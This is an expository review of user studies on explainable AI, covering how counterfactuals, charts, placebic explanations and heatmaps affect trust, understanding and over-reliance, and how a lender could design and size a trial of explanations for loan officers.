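Le and colleagues ran two experiments, one with the census income data and one with data about whether employees leave a company. Each had 90 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, divided into three groups of 30. A control group saw each person's details and the model's prediction. A second group also saw a table of counterfactuals. In one table, the model predicted with 91.5% confidence that a divorced or widowed service worker earned less than $50,000, and its confidence would have been 43.6% if the person had been married. The third group saw a graph of how the model's confidence changed with one feature, much like an ICE plot.

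The researchers tested understanding by asking all participants the same ten questions. In each, participants saw three people and had to choose the one whose prediction the model would be most confident about. They gained one point for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one, and they could also say that they didn't have enough information. Participants then rated their trust in the model, and those given explanations rated their satisfaction with them.

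The table gives the effect size, r, for each explanation compared with the control group. An r of 0 means no difference. An r of 0.62 means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the explanation would score higher about 81% of the time, counting each tie as half.

| | Income: table | Income: graph | Employees: table | Employees: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
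| Stated trust | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The gains in understanding are large, but the test favored the groups that saw explanations. Both explanations displayed the model's confidence for similar cases, which was the subject of the questions, and the control group saw no confidence figures. Part of the gain may therefore come from the figures rather than the counterfactuals. A fourth group that saw only the confidence figures would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

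The trust results are less certain than they look. With two groups of 30, an r of 0.21 would normally give a p-value of about 0.16, which is compatible with chance, but the paper reports one below 0.001. This could happen if the test treated each person's eight trust ratings as if they came from eight people. The other three trust results are large enough to survive a stricter test. But Le and colleagues didn't measure whether trust rose more for correct predictions than for wrong ones, so the experiments can't show that trust became better calibrated.

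The researchers expected graphs to be easier to understand than tables but found no evidence of this. The difference in understanding was 0.23 in the income experiment and 0.03 in the employee experiment, and neither was statistically significant. Participants trusted the graphs more and found them more satisfying in the income experiment, but not in the employee experiment. Those two differences (0.26 and 0.28) were small enough that a stricter test might not have confirmed them.

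Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, report the same 180 participants, so the paper isn't a replication. It gives r as above 0.41 for every comparison with the control group, which doesn't fit the earlier trust figures of 0.21 and 0.34. Its new contribution is an analysis of 1,112 short texts in which participants gave reasons for their answers. These show that people misread tables and graphs in different ways:

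- Tables led people to look for the most similar example instead of a trend. The model was surest that employees on low pay would leave. One participant had to choose between daily rates of 200, 201 and 247, and picked 247 because it was closest to an example of 400 in the table.
- People with tables often refused to answer because the example differed from the case in the question. The researchers recorded this 21 times with tables and never with graphs.
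- People with graphs were often unwilling to extend a line beyond its ends. This happened 15 times with graphs and three times with tables.
- When the employee data used numbers for categories such as job level, people assumed that confidence rose steadily with the number. This caused 39 wrong answers with tables and 21 with graphs. Nobody made the mistake with the income data, where categories had names.

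A company can easily prevent these errors by labeling categories in words, drawing curves over the full range of values that users will see, and not using a few examples to show a trend.

### Counterfactual and causal explanations

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested whether counterfactuals are better than a plain reason. They cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any test with users.

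In one study, 127 participants learned to predict the output of an app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app used five features: units of alcohol, drinking time, weight, gender, and whether the person had eaten. After each of 40 practice cases, participants saw the right answer. One group also read what would have changed it, such as drinking three units instead of four. A second group read what caused it, such as drinking four units. The control group read only whether the person was over the limit. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases with no feedback or explanations.

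| | Counterfactual | Causal | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the app's output | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (out of 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations made people's predictions about five percentage points more accurate than the control group's. They did not improve accuracy significantly more than causal explanations did, although people found them far more satisfying and trusted them more. A company that chose between the two on satisfaction alone would have greatly overestimated how much more its users learned from counterfactuals.

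The causal group's low ratings make sense because participants could already see that John had drunk four units. An American credit refusal letter that names only "card utilisation" has a similar weakness.

Participants also did better on gender and on whether the person had eaten than on features with many possible values, and they improved with practice only on these two features. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values explains the difference. All three features in the lender's formula have many values, so applicants may find explanations of them harder to learn from than tests with yes-or-no features would suggest.

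### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model of the census income data. Six used an additive model with its own charts, and five used boosted trees with SHAP charts. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they replaced the age of one in ten high earners with 38, the average, which made predicted income jump at that age.

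On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Four saw something odd about age 38, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. Yet the participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One commented on the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and freely available.

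The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They were less confident in the model than the others were, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated the model as unready for deployment, and 14.2% were neutral.

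Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on the charts for single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the global charts. Around half didn't understand the axes at all and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The lender's staff could make the same mistake with the −0.5 for income on the z scale.

The survey also had some encouraging results. People who were more confident in their understanding tended to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). Those who used the additive model read its charts better than SHAP users read theirs, which supports Rudin's preference for transparent models, though the two groups had different models as well as different charts. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better, but were less confident in the model and less willing to deploy it. A company should therefore be wary of enthusiasm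 for a model, and could check whether its strongest supporters understand the charts by asking them to describe the axes.

### Explanations with no content

If people take charts at face value, merely seeing an explanation may raise their trust. In an often-cited experiment, social psychologists found something similar at a library photocopier. When someone asked to go first without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When they added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost the same as with a real reason.

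Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how explanations affect trust using a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, and ten received real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were. The other ten received placebic explanations, which were worded like reasons but gave no information, such as that the app needed the details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

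| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic explanations worked about as well as the real ones, and slightly more people thought they understood the app after reading the placebic ones. With such small groups, Eiband and colleagues reported no statistical tests, and the difference in salad choices (four against none) would arise by chance about 9% of the time. They recommend that future studies include a placebic group, because a comparison with no explanation can't show whether people responded to the content or merely to being given a reason. Neither Le and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included one in their experiments.

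Later evidence on poor explanations is mixed. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task in which they could hardly judge its answers. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite effect on behaviour when people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. People have opinions about pop songs, so they may have felt able to reject a reason they disagreed with.

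### Newer experiments on confidence

Several experiments have measured people's confidence before and after they see a model's output. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation, either a heatmap or text written by a language model.

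| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right. The results were much better when they gave other people logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants rated a language model's explanations highest for clarity and understanding, and those who read them gave the most correct answers. Readers can check a written argument against the question, but there is little they can check in a heatmap over an abstract pattern.

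People can also become more confident as their judgments become less accurate. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news articles first without help, then again with a label and an explanation from a GPT model. Their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, whether or not the AI's label matched the reference label. When the AI was entirely wrong, participants' agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%. Confidence rose with every type of explanation, so the increase may have come from the AI's label or from seeing the article a second time.

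Two other experiments included a group that saw the AI's output without an explanation, and neither found that explanations added confidence. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people with AI advice were slightly more confident than people without it, but adding an explanation made no difference. Participants' confidence already matched their accuracy fairly well. An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation. Average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively. People were a little more confident when the AI was right and clearly more confident when it was more certain, but the type of explanation had no overall effect on their confidence.

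When explanations raise users' trust, much of the increase may come from users feeling that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts produced by explanation methods, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised perceived trust, and perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase. But participants in the placebic group of the nutrition study also felt that they understood the app, so a company can't assume that users who feel they understand a system actually understand it.

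### Clinicians and other professionals

Professionals might respond differently, since they know the field and have more at stake. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior doctor to estimate a foetus's age from ultrasound images. Each participant judged 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of training images.

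The clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.18 to 3.33 out of 5 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 3.39 when they also saw the explanation. The second increase is tiny, and practice may account for it because the explanation always came last. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 after the explanations, a change that could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians said the explanations helped, while others found them confusing or noticed that the model didn't judge images as they would. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve their estimates, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would find them helpful.

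Reviews of medical studies are more positive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 assessments of trust or confidence, of which 24 reported an increase. Seven were mixed, one found no effect, and one found a decrease because the explanations highlighted the wrong areas. This count can't show whether the added trust was warranted. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations raised clinicians' trust, while confusing explanations or ones poorly suited to the task could lower it.

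Professionals may also welcome explanations without changing what they do. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked having reasons for the AI's advice on shift plans, but the reasons didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, which is worrying because they would have found any mistake in the plan. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also valued explanations, but said trust grows with experience of a system that performs consistently.

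### Why the results conflict

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The relationship is real but weak, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies covered very different tasks and users, and four differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement among their results.

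The most obvious difference between the studies is what they measured. Le and colleagues asked about trust in the model and found an increase, while the experiments that found no change mostly asked how sure people were of their own decisions. A representative can trust a model more in general without feeling surer of their decision about a particular applicant.

The counterfactuals that greatly improved understanding included figures for the model's confidence, while the Shapley charts that did not improve calibration omitted them. This suggests that a lender should show staff the probability along with the reasons.

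Users also need something to check an explanation against. They can check an argument against the logic question it answers, or a comment about a song against their own taste, but few people can tell whether a nutrition app's calculation for a meal is correct. Placebic explanations are likely to be most persuasive when users find them hardest to check.

Finally, feedback probably affects whether an explanation raises trust. The causal explanations that Warren and colleagues tested gave almost as little information as the placebic ones, since they repeated a fact already on the screen, but they didn't raise trust. Participants in that study had seen the right answer 40 times, whereas users of the nutrition app never learned whether its advice was good. Loan staff are more like the app's users, because they learn outcomes late or, for refused applicants, never.

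None of these experiments tested credit staff, but a lender can run its own using past loans whose outcomes it knows. It could show one group of staff only the model's probability, a second group the probability with Shapley values, and a third the probability with an uninformative sentence such as "the model considered the applicant's details". All three groups would rate their confidence in each of the same predictions, some correct and some incorrect. The Shapley values would be worth showing if they raised confidence in correct predictions relative to incorrect ones by more than the uninformative sentence did.

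## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

A lender can ask its staff how confident they feel after reading an explanation, but what it gains or loses depends on their decisions. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 yes-or-no cases with the help of a model that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer follows 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, these figures rise to 95% and 70%:

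| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| **Correct decisions** | **82** | **82** |
| Cases in which the officer agreed with the model | 82 | 90 |

The officer agrees with the model in eight more cases but does not decide more cases correctly. This explanation might well have looked successful in a study that measured only agreement or confidence.

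The outcome depends on the model's accuracy. Here, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so following one percentage point more of the right advice offsets a four-point increase in over-reliance. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it would offset a 19-point increase. An explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often will therefore raise their accuracy if the model is accurate enough, but letting the model decide alone would raise it further.

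*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier experiments in which explanations made people more accurate, but in each of them the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it helped. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

### When the AI is no better than its users

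Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as the people using it, so that nobody could do well by always agreeing with it. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for Amazon book reviews, or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

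Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for the answer to a logic question. Participants found out after each case whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for high scores.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either the person or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and logic questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the 100-case example. Replacing the software's highlights with phrases chosen by a person made no significant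 difference.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could correctly judge the reviews the AI got wrong on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed its obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

### A transparent model and a third bathroom

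An alternative to a post hoc explanation is to show users the model's formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this improves decisions in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or a black box. All participants saw the same apartments, and the same predictions for the ordinary ones, so differences in their behaviour came from how the model was presented.

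People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied those predictions.

A formula for estimating apartment prices added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the mistake, yet they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result.

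Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

A lender could easily copy this warning. The credit formula would approve the applicant with no income, and a notice that few past borrowers had no income would probably help a loan officer more than seeing the formula's three weights.

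### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Explanations may not stop biased AI from misleading professionals. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read the records and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

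They then saw three cases with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The table shows how their accuracy changed from the 73%:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
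|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Some of the biased model's heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. This should have been a clear warning, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect with the biased model runs from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so a modest benefit is possible. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

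Smaller studies of doctors also found little benefit. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated patients. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple feature attribution did not increase the effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations affected their prescriptions, so a firm can't measure that effect with a questionnaire.

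*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase wasn't statistically significant, and because the heatmap always came last, practice could account for it.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

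*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing results in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results did not differ significantly by whether the AI gave explanations or by whether it showed its confidence.

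Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

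Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 the analysis included 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so stronger models had not changed the overall pattern.

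This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). That is encouraging where a person has to stay in charge, but it doesn't show that explanations help people recognise mistakes, because if the AI is usually better than the person, agreeing with it more often is enough to produce such a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

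In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations increased appropriate reliance, meaning that people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice more often overall. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and 3.8 when it broke the recommendation into parts. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

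### Mazes with the path drawn in

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five experiments, 731 people tried to identify the true exit of mazes with four possible exits. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, slightly less often than people in the pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. The path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so these participants could check the answer by following the path.

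On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn path made no detectable difference to over-reliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The format of the explanation mattered as much as the size of the maze. When the path was a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. When the drawn line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

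Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the drawn path saves little work. Checking a long list of directions takes about as much effort as solving the maze. Consistent with this, over-reliance also fell when participants earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent.

This account explains many of the disappointing results elsewhere, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Every mistake was a line through a wall, which anyone who looked for it could see, and few mistakes in business are as easy to spot.

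### Whether the user can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch.

Highlighting the text that supports an AI's answer makes some answers easier to check than others. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a reliable source, the reader can accept the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may turn negative later.

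Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness matters little to someone deciding a single case. A justification that the AI made up after its prediction can still help if the reader can check it, while a perfectly faithful list of a thousand weights won't help someone in a hurry. Fok and Weld limit this claim to individual decisions. An auditor who wants to know how the model will behave next year still needs faithful explanations, and so does a lender writing refusal letters.

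One paper sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw its answer and confidence without an explanation.

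Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, which makes the perfect split less convincing. Their classification also leaves room for judgement. They class the written arguments about logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as unverifiable, yet Cohen and colleagues got their best results with written explanations of questions from the same exam. One possible reason for the difference is that Bansal and colleagues wrote a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, so checking an argument may have been nearly as hard as answering the question. A fairer test would first measure how long people take to check each explanation, then see whether that time predicts the benefit. The maze experiments come closest because they deliberately varied the effort required.

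The apartment and hospital experiments largely fit the argument. A formula or heatmap can't confirm a price or a diagnosis. It can show that the model relied on something it clearly shouldn't have, such as a third bathroom or an old person's bones, but participants made little use of this. Fok and Weld expect such clues to help only rarely, since a model can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. A user who does reject the advice still has to solve the problem alone. The book review experiment fits less well, because people who saw highlights did better when the AI was wrong, even though highlights don't let users verify its answer.

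Newer evidence suggests that explanations can help people judge a chatbot's claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested references that link each claim about a dataset to the steps of the analysis behind it. People rated correct claims as more accurate with the references than without an explanation. In a second experiment, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the references than with either no explanation or the program code for the analysis, which is presumably harder to read. Participants only rated claims, so the experiments didn't test whether the references improve decisions.

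### What a loan officer can check

Lending seems a poor fit for this approach, because nobody can verify when someone applies whether they will repay. Fok and Weld point out that two borrowers with identical applications can have different outcomes, and no explanation could have helped a lender tell them apart.

A loan officer can, however, check the inputs. If the explanation gives card utilisation as the main reason for a refusal, the officer can compare the recorded 60% with the applicant's card statement. If the statement shows 40%, the refusal was a mistake. A useful screen would therefore show the most influential features next to the documents they came from. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which tested it on loans.

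Before designing that screen, the lender should have its staff and its model judge the same past cases to find out which is better at the task. If the model is clearly better, letting staff overrule it whenever they disagree will probably make decisions worse. The lender could let staff overrule the model only to correct errors in the data or to account for facts the model doesn't have. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory too.

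The following choices are reasonable starting points for the officer's screen. They don't affect the applicant's legal right to a reason.

| Situation | What to show the officer |
|---|---|
| The officer can quickly check the main inputs | The most influential features, with their source documents |
| The officer can't check anything, and the model's confidence is well calibrated | The approval probability, with the explanation available on request |
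| The applicant is unlike those in the training data | A warning about the unusual feature, before the prediction |
| The decision is close or expensive to get wrong | The case file first, then the prediction after the officer has recorded a judgement |

### Asking for the user's judgement first

People who see an AI's answer straight away may never form their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of making people think first, called cognitive forcing. For each pictured meal, participants chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, made suggestions and explained them.

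In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covers 199 people, and the table shows how well they identified the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
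| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think first greatly reduced their over-reliance on the AI but barely changed their overall accuracy. They caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and about 67% of the time when forced to think first. When the AI was wrong, even those forced to think first did much worse than people who had no AI.

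The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the lender could choose the one that disrupts work least. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect modest differences.

People rated the forcing versions more complex, at an average of 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. A 30-second wait on each of 200 applications would also add 100 minutes in total.

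Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment also supports asking people for their own estimates first. About 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before learning that there was a model, then revised their estimates with its help. Unlike in the earlier experiments, people who saw the model's formula were no worse than others at correcting its mistakes. This experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so the evidence is weaker than for the warning message.

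A lender would do best to ask for a first judgement only when missing a mistake would be expensive, such as on large loans or applicants close to the threshold. For routine applications, the time lost and the good advice rejected could easily outweigh the benefit.

### Showing evidence for and against

Another approach is to show users the case against the model's answer as well as the case for it. Bansal and colleagues tested two versions. The first always highlighted the best evidence for each of the two most likely answers. The second, called adaptive, did this only when the AI's confidence was low and otherwise explained only the AI's answer.

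Neither version of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's confidence alone. The adaptive version did make them agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but a person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. Participants were also less likely to call explanations of both answers useful.

Fok and Weld discuss a more radical design in which the AI presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. They predict that this would help with tasks such as finding the nearest of three exits, where seeing the path to one exit proves very little but seeing the shortest path to each lets the user compare them. They didn't test this prediction.

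For an applicant near the threshold, the lender could show the strongest reason to approve and the strongest to refuse, with the documents behind each. This is worth including in a trial, but there isn't enough evidence to make it the default.

### Running a trial before deployment

A lender that tests its staff's confidence on past loans can measure how accurate their decisions are in the same trial. The trial can't show how well staff judge the kinds of applicants the lender has always refused, because the lender has no repayment records for them.

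The cases must include some that the model gets wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only correct advice, so its results can't reveal over-reliance. The lender should include wrong advice about as often as it expects the model to give it in practice, since people who see too many mistakes may become unusually cautious.

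It should then randomly assign staff to at least three groups. One works without the model, one sees its prediction and confidence, and one also sees the explanation. A fourth group could receive deliberately faulty explanations, which serve the same purpose as placebic ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* created faulty explanations by randomly re-pairing features with contributions and having experts remove any that happened to be plausible.

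The lender needs to record:

- the share of right advice that staff follow;
- the share of wrong advice that they follow;
- the number of correct decisions, and the cost of the incorrect ones;
- the time per case.

The cost of mistakes matters because two groups with the same score can make different ones. In the 100-case example, the explanation led the officer to accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones. If the wrong ones were mostly to approve people who later defaulted, the officer's decisions cost more even though the score stayed at 82.

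### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, the lender needs 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each person judges 40 cases and the model is wrong on eight, each group needs 49 people.

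That number is too low, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. To correct for this, the lender multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of relevant decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight decisions and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, and the lender needs 82 people per group.

Small changes in overall accuracy are much harder to detect. Detecting an improvement from 82% to 84% requires about 5,500 decisions per group, or 138 people judging 40 cases each, before the correction. Most lenders can't run a trial that large. They can make it smaller by having everyone work both with and without explanations, on different cases and in random order, so that each person serves as their own comparison.

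A small pilot helps to choose realistic figures. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used one to plan their first experiment, which had about 250 people in each group. They also registered their hypotheses in advance. This is a good habit for firms too, because a team that has spent months building an explanation tool will be tempted to pick whichever measure improved.

Language models may be able to help with the pilot. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) gave 14 models the materials from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which only explanations based on similar examples had improved people's accuracy. On a task about predicting incomes, all 14 models tended to rank the explanation types in the same order as people's results had, though the evidence was clear for only eight. On a text task, the models were so accurate without help that they were a poor substitute for people. A lender could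 use them to find a confusing screen before the trial, but not to estimate how often its officers will accept bad advice.

The main experiments described above used test cases instead of live decisions, and Vaccaro and colleagues warned in 2024 that such set-ups may not represent how organisations use AI. After a successful trial, the lender should therefore introduce the explanations for a random half of its applications and keep comparing the two halves. Within weeks, it can count how many data errors officers find and how often they overrule the model. Repayment takes much longer to measure, and by then officers may have stopped reading the explanations. Every few months, the lender should therefore also repeat the test that uses advice known to be wrong.
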